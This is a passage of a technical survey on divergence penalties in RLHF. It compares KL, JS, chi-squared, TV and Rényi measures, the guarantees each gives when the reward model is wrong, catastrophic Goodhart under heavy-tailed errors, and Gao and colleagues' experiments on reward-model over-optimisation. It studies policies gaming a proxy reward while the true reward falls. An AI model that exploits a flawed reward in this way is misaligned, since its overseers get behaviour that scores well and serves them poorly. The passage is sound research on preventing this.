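Guo, Long and colleagues (2021) argued in *CIM-PPO* that KL's asymmetry hurts training itself. They studied proximal policy optimisation, a common RL algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, and derived a condition under which the asymmetry of a KL penalty makes updates less efficient. They then replaced KL with a symmetric metric from signal processing. Their version did better than both the KL-penalised and the standard clipped algorithm on simulated control tasks, which involved no language models. They also dropped the mechanism that adjusts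 the KL penalty during training, so the comparison with the KL-penalised algorithm doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

### Small moves and projections

The asymmetry of KL fades as two distributions come closer together. Write the density ratio as 1 plus a small change and expand f around 1. The constant term is zero because f(1) = 0, and the linear term averages to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The leading term that remains is

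D_f(π || π_ref) ≈ ½ f″(1) × chi-squared(π || π_ref),

where f″(1) is the curvature of f at a density ratio of 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives a formal limit theorem for the ratio of the two sides. For KL in either direction, f″(1) is 1, so KL is about half of chi-squared. For JS it is a quarter, so JS is about an eighth. As *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) puts it in words, f-divergences may behave very differently far apart but are essentially identical nearby. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) adds that swapping the two distributions makes no difference at this order.

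Moving one percentage point of probability shows this. With a reference model at (0.9, 0.1) and a policy at (0.89, 0.11), chi-squared is 0.00111, reverse KL is 0.00054, forward KL is 0.00052 and JS is 0.00013. These four grow with the square of the move, while TV grows in proportion to it because its f has a kink at 1 and therefore no curvature there.

Bai and colleagues observed that reward grows with the square root of KL. This is expected for small changes to the policy, because KL grows with the square of the change. Chi-squared and JS divergence also grow this way, so the relation is no reason to prefer KL to them.

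The expansion requires density ratios close to 1. Next-token distributions often meet this condition, but the distributions over whole responses are far from meeting it when a policy is several nats from its reference model. Two measures may therefore agree closely at most token positions and still differ greatly on complete responses.

KL has a second defence that doesn't depend on small moves. Take a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. All policies with an average reward of at least 1.5 form such a set. Let π* be the member with the lowest KL from the reference model, which makes it the projection of the reference model onto the set. Every other member π then satisfies

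KL(π || π_ref) ≥ KL(π || π*) + KL(π* || π_ref).

Information theorists call this a Pythagorean relation, since squared lengths obey the same inequality when the angle at π* is at least 90 degrees. The inequality goes in the opposite direction to the triangle inequality. The earlier result for policies with the same average reward as an exponential tilt is a special case in which the two sides are equal.

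The inequality is useful in proofs. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an agent with an imperfect model of its environment and some facts that the true environment satisfies. Replacing the model with its projection onto the set of models consistent with those facts can't increase the KL from the true environment, because the true environment is in that set. Shenfeld and colleagues also use projections to analyse RL with a right-or-wrong reward. They split each training step into restricting the current policy to correct answers and then finding the closest policy that the model can represent. They prove that repeated steps converge under idealised conditions, including an exponential-family model that can represent a perfect solution.

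Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) shows that KL-penalised RL is a reverse-KL projection onto the set of policies the model can represent. However, an equal mixture of two such policies may not correspond to any setting of the network's weights. In that case the set isn't convex, and the Pythagorean relation may not hold on it.

### Saturation

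The square root of JS is a metric, but JS itself has an upper limit of log 2, or 0.693. Best-of-n sampling shows how soon this limit begins to matter. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives best-of-n formulas for several divergences and extends the proof to rewards that give different responses the same score. Like the KL formula, these formulas are upper bounds when responses can repeat. The JS figures below come from numerical integration with the same density ratio, n uⁿ⁻¹.

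| Measure | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.64 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.0 | None |
| Forward KL | 1.6 | 59 | 992 | 59,988 | None |
| Chi-squared | 1.3 | 31 | 499 | 29,999 | None |
| TV | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.992 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| JS | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.676 | 0.6925 | 0.6931 |

Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 draws adds about 4.1 nats of KL but only 0.016 to JS and 0.008 to TV. An exact calculation would still rank the two policies correctly, but an estimate of JS with an error of 0.02 might not. This matters because the most heavily optimised policies are often the ones people most want to compare. Chi-squared and forward KL, by contrast, grow almost in proportion to n.

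JS saturates because TV does. Vajda's bounds, rescaled to the usual definitions, are

½ [(1 + TV) log(1 + TV) + (1 − TV) log(1 − TV)] ≤ JS ≤ TV log 2.

At n = 1,000, TV is 0.992. Any two distributions with that TV have a JS between 0.667 and 0.688, regardless of the reward or response length.

JS gets close to its limit on long responses even when training changes each token only slightly. The overlap of two distributions, Σ √(π π_ref), is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no responses. If tokens are independent, the overlap for a whole response is the product of the overlaps at each token. A change of 0.05 nats of KL per token leaves an overlap of about 0.9875 at one token, but only 0.9875⁴⁰⁰, or 0.0065, over 400 tokens. TV is at least 1 minus the overlap, so it exceeds 0.99, and JS exceeds 0.67. Doubling the length of the response would double the KL from 20 nats to 40 but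 hardly change JS.

This makes JS a poor measure for complete responses from a heavily trained model. It is much more useful for single tokens, since the JS between the two models' next-token distributions is usually well below the limit. The difficulty is then combining the per-token values into a measure for the whole response.

### Why token-level JS does not add up

If a fair coin toss decides whether the policy or the reference model writes a response, JS is the average amount of information the response gives about the result of the toss. The result contains only one bit, or log 2 nats, so no response can reveal more than that, however long it is, and JS has the same upper limit.

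Each token contributes whatever it adds to the evidence from the text before it. Suppose a reader of the opening y_<t can already tell that the policy wrote it with probability

α = π(y_<t) / [π(y_<t) + π_ref(y_<t)].

The information in the next token is then a skewed JS, which weights the two models by α and 1 − α instead of equally:

JS_α(p, q) = α KL(p || αp + (1 − α)q) + (1 − α) KL(q || αp + (1 − α)q),

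where p and q are the two next-token distributions. *Sparse but Critical* proves that the whole-response JS is exactly the sum of these terms over token positions, with each term averaged over openings from the equal mixture of the two models. The weight α changes with every opening, so the terms depend on the history as well as on the two distributions being compared.

Suppose every token is an independent choice between two words, which the reference model picks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The JS between their distributions for a single token is 0.368 nats at every position. The first token adds this full amount to the JS between whole sequences. After reading it, one can tell which model wrote the text with 90% confidence, so the second token adds only 0.146 and the third 0.083. Summing the single-token JS over two tokens would give 0.736,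 which is above the maximum JS of ln 2, or about 0.693. KL can be summed this way, and it rises by 1.758 nats with each token.

An average of ordinary token-level JS describes how much next-token predictions have changed, but it isn't the JS between the two models' responses. It can still be used to bound that quantity. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q minimizes the weighted sum of KLs, so replacing it with the equal mixture cannot lower the sum, and the skewed JS is therefore never more than twice the ordinary one. This means the whole-response JS is at most twice the sum of ordinary token-level JS, averaged over openings from both models. For long responses, this bound will often exceed log 2, the maximum value of JS, and so give no information.

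The choice of openings also makes JS more work to compute than reverse KL. Reverse KL needs only responses sampled from the policy, which RL training already produces. The exact decomposition of JS also needs responses from the reference model, and the probability of each opening under both models to calculate α.

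## What each measure guarantees when the reward is wrong

People penalise movement from the reference model largely because they don't fully trust the reward. The proxy reward used in training can be treated as the true reward plus an error. If training raises the average proxy reward by 2 and the average error by 1.5, the average true reward rises by only 0.5. A guarantee about the true reward therefore needs a limit on how much the average error can rise when the policy moves by a given amount. Each measure gives such a limit for a particular class of errors, and the classes differ in how extreme the error's rare values may be.

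### How far an average can move

The simplest class is scores with a known range. Fine-tuning changes the average score by Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y)) r(y). For scores between 0 and 1, this change is largest when r is 1 for every response that became more likely and 0 for the rest, and it then equals the total variation distance (TV). If the scores span a range of width R, the average can change by at most R × TV.

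JS and KL give limits for the same class, because TV is at most √(2 JS) and, by Pinsker's inequality, at most √(KL/2). *TMS* (Khan, Liu et al., 2026) uses the KL version to limit how much fine-tuning can change a model's benchmark scores. Its limit, √(2 KL), is twice as large as necessary because the proof bounds the change by twice the TV. With the tighter limit of √(KL/2), a KL of 0.02 nats can change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, which any change in accuracy would satisfy.

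KL also gives a limit for some rewards with no maximum. Call a reward sub-Gaussian with scale σ if its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, in the sense that the reference average of exp(s(r − r̄)) is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s, where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. The proof uses the earlier formula for a policy's KL from the exponential tilt. That KL is never negative, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the formula's log Z term, so

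gain in average reward ≤ β KL(π || π_ref) + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β, and the best choice, β = σ/√(2 KL), gives a limit of σ√(2 KL). When the reward is normally distributed, the exponential tilt reaches this limit exactly. Mroueh points out that no training algorithm can exceed it. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to KL to the limit. At 10 nats, a normally distributed reward can rise by at most 4.5 standard deviations and an exponentially distributed one by at most 12.6.

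A bound on the gain from chi-squared requires only that the reward r have a finite standard deviation σ under the reference model. The gain is Σ π_ref (π/π_ref − 1)(r − r̄), where r̄ is the mean reward under the reference model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by σ√(chi-squared), the product of the two factors' root mean squares under the reference model.

A cap on the density ratio gives a guarantee with even fewer assumptions. If no response is more than M times as likely as it was under the reference model, the average of any non-negative cost is at most M times its reference average, because each term in the sum grows by at most a factor of M. This holds even if the cost is unknown. Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, use this bound. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference model's responses, as ranked by the proxy, so M is 1/q. For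 best-of-n, M is n, because the density ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n.

| Measure | Condition on the reward | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| TV | Range of width R | Change of R × TV |
| JS | Range of width R | Change of R√(2 JS) |
| Reverse KL | Sub-Gaussian with scale σ | Gain of σ√(2 KL) |
| Chi-squared | Finite standard deviation σ | Change of σ√(chi-squared) |
| Density-ratio cap M | Non-negative, with a finite average | M times the reference average |

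A limit that covers more kinds of reward is looser than a narrower one when both apply. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL of 5.91 nats and a chi-squared of about 499. If the reward is normally distributed, the KL limit on the gain in reward is 3.4 standard deviations and the chi-squared limit is 22, while the actual gain is 3.2. A cap on the probability ratio is hard to maintain over long texts, because token-level ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 400 tokens makes the whole response 53 times as likely.

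### A rare response made less rare

Suppose the reference model gives a response from a certain group one time in a million, and the policy does so one time in a thousand. All other responses keep their relative proportions. To compare the measures' different scales, the last column of the table shows a change that gives the same value of each measure in a model that used to answer "yes" half the time.

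| Measure | Value | Equivalent change in "yes", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.001 | To 50.1% |
| Forward KL | 0.001 | To 52.2% |
| JS | 0.00034 | To 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 0.0059 | To 55.4% |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 | To 99.95% |
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 | None, since the ratio cannot exceed 2 |

If the rare responses have a proxy reward of a million and the others have zero, the average proxy reward rises from 1 to 1,000. The reverse KL for this change is about the same as for answering "yes" 55% of the time instead of 50%. JS and TV are even less sensitive to this change, so replacing KL with either of them makes the problem worse.

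The reward's standard deviation under the reference model is about 1,000, so the chi-squared limit on the gain is about 999, almost exactly the actual gain. The TV limit is also 999, but computing it requires knowing that no reward exceeds a million. Because the reward is so skewed, the KL limit requires a sub-Gaussian scale of about 190,000, which allows a gain of about 20,700.

The difference comes from how each measure weights a large density ratio. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that the KL penalty on a response grows linearly with its log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. For a response that has become 1,000 times likelier, the penalty is log 1,000, or 6.9, under KL and 999 under chi-squared. If the policy gives such responses one time in a thousand, they add about 0.007 to the KL divergence and 1 to the chi-squared divergence.

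### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy within the limit exceeds the target.

The construction extends the rare-response example. It raises the total probability of all responses with a reward above t to c/t, which raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL is roughly (c/t) log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference probability of a reward above t. With an exponential tail, log(1/P(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the KL stays roughly constant as t increases. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero.

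Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability P(t) = 1/t³. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a reward above 10⁶ to 0.001, the average reward rises by at least 1,000 and the KL divergence is about 0.034 nats. If it instead raises the probability of a reward above 10⁹ to 0.000001, the average still rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.00005 nats. Chi-squared divergence increases from 10¹² in the first case to 10¹⁵ in the second.

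Chi-squared fails the same way when the reward's variance is infinite. If P(t) is 1/t^1.5, the same construction has a chi-squared of about c²/√t, which also shrinks to zero as t grows. TV, JS and forward KL fail for every reward without an upper limit, even a normally distributed one, because moving a probability of c/t changes them by an amount that shrinks to zero as t grows. A fixed cap still holds in all these cases if the reward is non-negative and its reference average is finite.

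Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight whole responses by their reward and then compute the next-token probabilities that give the reweighted distribution. They also prove that when KL is small, the average of a light-tailed reward stays close to its average under the reference model. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL, and a true reward no better than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

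The theorem proves that such policies exist, but RL may never find them. A trainer that learns from its own samples must draw one of the extreme responses before it can reinforce it, and a reward of a billion would be easy to spot in a log. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might still rise.

They also argue that the problem can occur without a KL penalty. Suppose we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds t, and the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference model's average as t rises, because extreme scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors. This selection caps the density ratio at 1/q, where q is the share of responses kept. Raising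 t lowers q and loosens the cap, so the cap's protection is lost too.

### Light tails and the independence assumption

Kwa and colleagues also show that the true reward of the best KL-penalised policy grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that the true reward has no upper limit, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. When the tails are thin enough for the exponential tilt to exist at every β, this follows because the tilt multiplies each probability by exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β), and under independence the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward. Training therefore improves the true reward as if the error were absent.

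Independence is a strong assumption, and the obvious ways to weaken it fail. In one counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the true reward is between −1 and 1, the error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise, the error is zero. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality. But only mediocre responses have errors, so almost all very high proxy scores come from them. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average true reward back to zero.

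Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also select for high proxy scores, but study two other kinds of dependence between the true reward and the error. In the first, the two are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance. The true reward then still rises without limit, whatever their correlation, although the proxy's correlation with the true reward among the selected responses falls to zero. In the second, the true reward is exponentially distributed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true reward is small. Selection then drives the true reward from its mean of 1 to zero, its lowest possible value, so optimising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the damage.

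To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then ran an adversarial search for token sequences with extreme rewards. The highest-scoring sequence received 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. The policy described earlier, which prints that sequence 1% of the time at a KL of 13.35 nats, would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, far less than simple selection achieves at that KL.

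This is moderately good evidence of light tails in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation would not occur, yet Gao and colleagues saw it with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are dependent, although Gao's reward models might also have had heavier tails. If dependence is the cause, a KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

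A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart directly, but when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, the bound removes differences between extreme outcomes. For instance, if a trading agent's rewards are clipped profits, it gets no extra reward for making a very large gain larger or a very large loss smaller.

### From KL to a density-ratio cap

KL, chi-squared and the density-ratio cap are points on a single scale, the Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1,

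D_α(π || π_ref) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ π_ref (π/π_ref)^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is log(1 + chi-squared), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. It never falls as α rises, so a limit of 10 nats is at least as strict at a higher order.

If the reference model gives a response once in a billion times, a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can give it up to about 52% of the time. If the 10 nats instead bound the Rényi divergence of order 2, the limit is 0.47%. At infinite order, it is 0.0022%, or one response in 45,000.

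*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to extend the guarantees to heavier tails. It considers rewards whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). The tails are sub-Gaussian when θ is 2 and heavy when θ is below 1.

One of their examples, restated here for best-of-n, shows how KL fails for this class. The policy uses best-of-n with probability 1/log n and otherwise answers like the reference model. Its KL stays below 1 nat for every n, because the KL of best-of-n is less than log n, and mixing divides it by at least log n. With θ = ½, the average reward is 2 under the reference model, and under the mixed policy it is about 17 when n is a million and 31 when n is a trillion. It keeps growing with n.

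For any order above 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain finite. The limit grows like the budget raised to the power 1/θ, which is faster for heavier tails. The bound is loose for small changes because its added constants permit a positive gain even when the divergence is zero. It therefore rules out unlimited inflation of the reward but doesn't show that a small movement is harmless. They also show that pure best-of-n avoids unlimited inflation. Its Rényi divergence is at most log n at every order, and its reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ).

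### Chi-squared and coverage

Reward models often go wrong simply because they learned from too few examples. Huang and colleagues show that chi-squared measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's responses carries over to a trained policy's. They define the coverage coefficient of a policy as the average of its density ratio over its own responses,

C(π) = Σ π(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = 1 + chi-squared.

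By Cauchy–Schwarz, the reward model's average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most √C(π) times its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, where C(π) is the policy's coverage coefficient. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and C(π) is 100, the average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most 1. KL gives no comparable bound, because a policy with a small KL can have an arbitrarily large C(π).

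The choice of penalty also changes how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability relative to the reference model. Huang and colleagues use chi-squared plus KL. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy's density ratio z then satisfies β(z + log z) = r − constant. Density ratios average 1 under the reference model, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and its z + log z is also at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so z + log z is at most 1 + R/β for every response, and no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. With KL alone, the equation is β log z = r − constant, and the same argument gives a looser limit of exp(R/β). When R/β is 10, the two limits are 11 and about 22,026.

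χPO combines the chi-squared and KL penalties by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's formula uses log z, where z is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, and χPO replaces log z with z + log z. χPO keeps the KL term, log z, because under chi-squared alone the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the formula that links rewards to probabilities no longer holds.

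The main theorem on χPO shows that, to come within ε of a comparison policy's true reward, χPO needs a number of labelled comparisons roughly proportional to that policy's coverage coefficient divided by ε². The reference model's own coefficient is 1, so with enough data the trained policy cannot be much worse than the reference model. For DPO, the number depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent, even when a good policy is well covered.

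The guarantee comes with several assumptions:

- The comparison pairs come from the reference model, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two true rewards.
- The model can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty.
- The rewards implied by the policies' density ratios are bounded, and the required sample grows exponentially with the range of the true reward.
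- The best β depends on the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, which nobody knows in advance. A default choice gives a weaker guarantee.

The theorem therefore covers errors from limited data. If annotators systematically prefer confident falsehoods, training on more comparisons will reproduce that preference more accurately. The coefficient is also at least e^KL and can be very large for long responses. For a comparison policy 20 nats from the reference model, it is at least 485 million, so the guarantee is informative mainly for comparison policies within a few nats of the reference.

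### Counting the states a policy visits

So far, this section has treated a response as a single choice. An agent that acts over many steps also changes the situations it will face, and comparing its choices in each situation can miss this. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions that policies visit, usually with less weight on later steps.

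In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on insulin's cost. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step, so its action distributions look close to the original policy's. Over time, though, the patients' glucose levels go far outside the healthy range, and the occupancy measures differ greatly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties on action distributions can guarantee a minimum true reward.

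Their own guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the original policy visits. Rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder with the same mean and standard deviation. Chi-squared between the occupancy measures limits how much the average remainder can rise, which gives

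true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)].

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared of 1, the proxy can rise by at most one standard deviation. If it rises by that much, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by less than 0.6 standard deviations, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and derive the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

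true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(chi-squared − (proxy gain)²).

In the same example, the guaranteed rise is 0.8 instead of 0.5 because this bound subtracts the part of the movement that the proxy gain explains. Both results require that the trained policy never visits a state or takes an action that the original policy never would. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for those states and actions, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad.

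For single-turn RLHF, occupancy measures and response distributions are equivalent, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the response ends the episode. The difference matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. If we compare occupancy measures, we still have to choose a divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that their result about heavy tails also applies to KL between occupancy measures. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared penalties generally matched or beat KL penalties.

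### Coverage collapse with a correct reward

A KL penalty can fail to preserve good responses even when the reward is exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the average number of draws a model needs to produce an optimal response. This differs from the coverage coefficient above, which compares two policies and involves no reward.

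In one constructed problem, there is a single prompt, and the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Training uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind many RL algorithms, with exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. The optimal response still becomes exponentially rare during training, while the average reward rises at every step. REINFORCE then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The exponent grows like 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best reward, so making ε four times smaller roughly doubles the exponent. Best-of-n needs only a few draws on the same problem.

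Progress can stall partly because each update to a response's score is proportional to the response's current probability. A common, fairly good response can therefore gain probability at the expense of a rarer, perfect one. As the perfect response becomes rarer, its updates shrink.

The theorem holds for every strength of KL penalty to the base model. The policy can come within ε of the best reward only if the penalty is weak, with a β of about ε or less, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the damage is done. Reverse KL also penalizes dropped responses only lightly. Removing a response that the base model gives a sixth of the time produces a reverse KL of only log 1.2, or 0.18 nats. Chi-squared is 0.2 and the largest density ratio is 1.2, so the measures that best prevent rare responses from becoming common do little to stop good ones from disappearing. Forward KL is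 infinite when a response is removed entirely.

The result is a worst case for one algorithm and doesn't show how often collapse happens in real training, though Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect it to persist in more complex settings. To prevent collapse, they propose keeping a strong KL penalty and repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy. If each round comes close enough to its own optimum, then for most prompts the policy from every round gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did.

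## Experiments with a known true reward: does KL track over-optimisation?

The guarantees above limit how much a reward can change for a given divergence, but they don't determine when further training starts to do harm. Finding that point requires measuring the true reward repeatedly during optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Several groups have therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

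### A reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used a GPT-3-family language model to generate pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and plotted gold reward against d = √KL(π || π_ref). For best-of-n, they calculated the KL with the usual formula, which gives an upper bound.

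The gold reward first rose with the proxy reward, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores are this erratic on any single prompt, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

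### The two fitted curves

Two coefficients, a and b, describe each curve. Coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and b sets how soon it begins to fall. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
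| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but one extrapolated much worse and another needed a third coefficient.

They chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This sixtyfold increase in n raises √KL only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation is shorter than it sounds. For RL, they fitted the curve to the low-KL part of their runs and compared it with the rest, but they did not predict those results in advance.

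If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy (half, if the variances were equal) and would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to proxies that fail on responses unlike those they were trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods, and in RL the same value of a fit every proxy size. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward from the proxy's size.

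Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is modest evidence that, for one training method and one proxy, KL is a good guide to where over-optimisation begins.

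### Why RL spends more KL than best-of-n

KL was a poor measure for comparing over-optimisation across methods. RL reached the same gold reward at a much higher KL than best-of-n, and also over-optimised at a much higher KL. The KL of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while in PPO without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". Taking the square root of KL doesn't help, because it ranks policies in the same order.

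They give two reasons why policies with the same KL can differ in how much they have been optimised. First, a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. Suppose a typical response contains 20 independent choices between two equally good wordings, and the reference model picks each wording half the time. A policy that always picks the same one has moved by 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, which is more than best-of-60,000, but its reward hasn't changed. Second, a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on behaviour. If the reference model begins its answers with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, a policy that always begins with "Yes" could reverse half of all answers with a KL of only 0.69 nats.

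The earlier result on exponential tilts shows that the wasted movement is the policy's KL from the tilt with the same average proxy reward. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the tilt and found that PPO can waste a lot of movement.

Published curves may differ partly because researchers estimate KL differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models. They used the formula for best-of-n, but for PPO they averaged half the squared log-ratio, which is close to the KL only when the probability ratios are close to 1. If every response had a log-ratio of 10, the KL would be 10 nats, but this estimate would be 50.

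### The proxy score as a yardstick

Gao and colleagues suggest measuring optimisation by the proxy score itself, since both RL and best-of-n are meant to raise it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did.

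The proxy score doesn't change when the policy moves in ways that don't affect the reward. For a given proxy and reference model, it ranks policies in the same order as the minimum KL needed to reach their scores, so it in effect counts only that part of the KL. However, a score of 1.5 under one proxy need not mean the same as 1.5 under another, and Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies before comparing them. Some training methods have no separate reward model, so they don't provide this score.

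### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these RL runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

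In the same runs, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores at a given KL than policies trained without one, but no higher gold reward. Policies with equal proxy scores could therefore differ in gold reward if their penalties differed. This made KL the better measure for comparing PPO runs with different penalties, though the proxy score was better for comparing PPO with best-of-n.

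PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL from the reference model, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did. The researchers don't know why.

Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty lowered the gold reward more than the comparison with early stopping would suggest. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With a single proxy, a KL penalty of 0.2 ended over-optimisation in PPO but left the policy with a clearly lower gold reward. Stopping exactly at the peak would have avoided this loss, so the penalty either stopped the policy too early or changed the gold-reward curve.

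They had more success with a better proxy, which gave each response the lowest score from five reward models trained with different random seeds. Best-of-n then showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. In PPO, the same proxy with a KL penalty of only 0.01 prevented over-optimisation without notably reducing performance. The KL at which harm begins therefore depends on the reward as well as the policy, so no single KL limit is safe for every proxy.

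### Does √KL add up over rounds?

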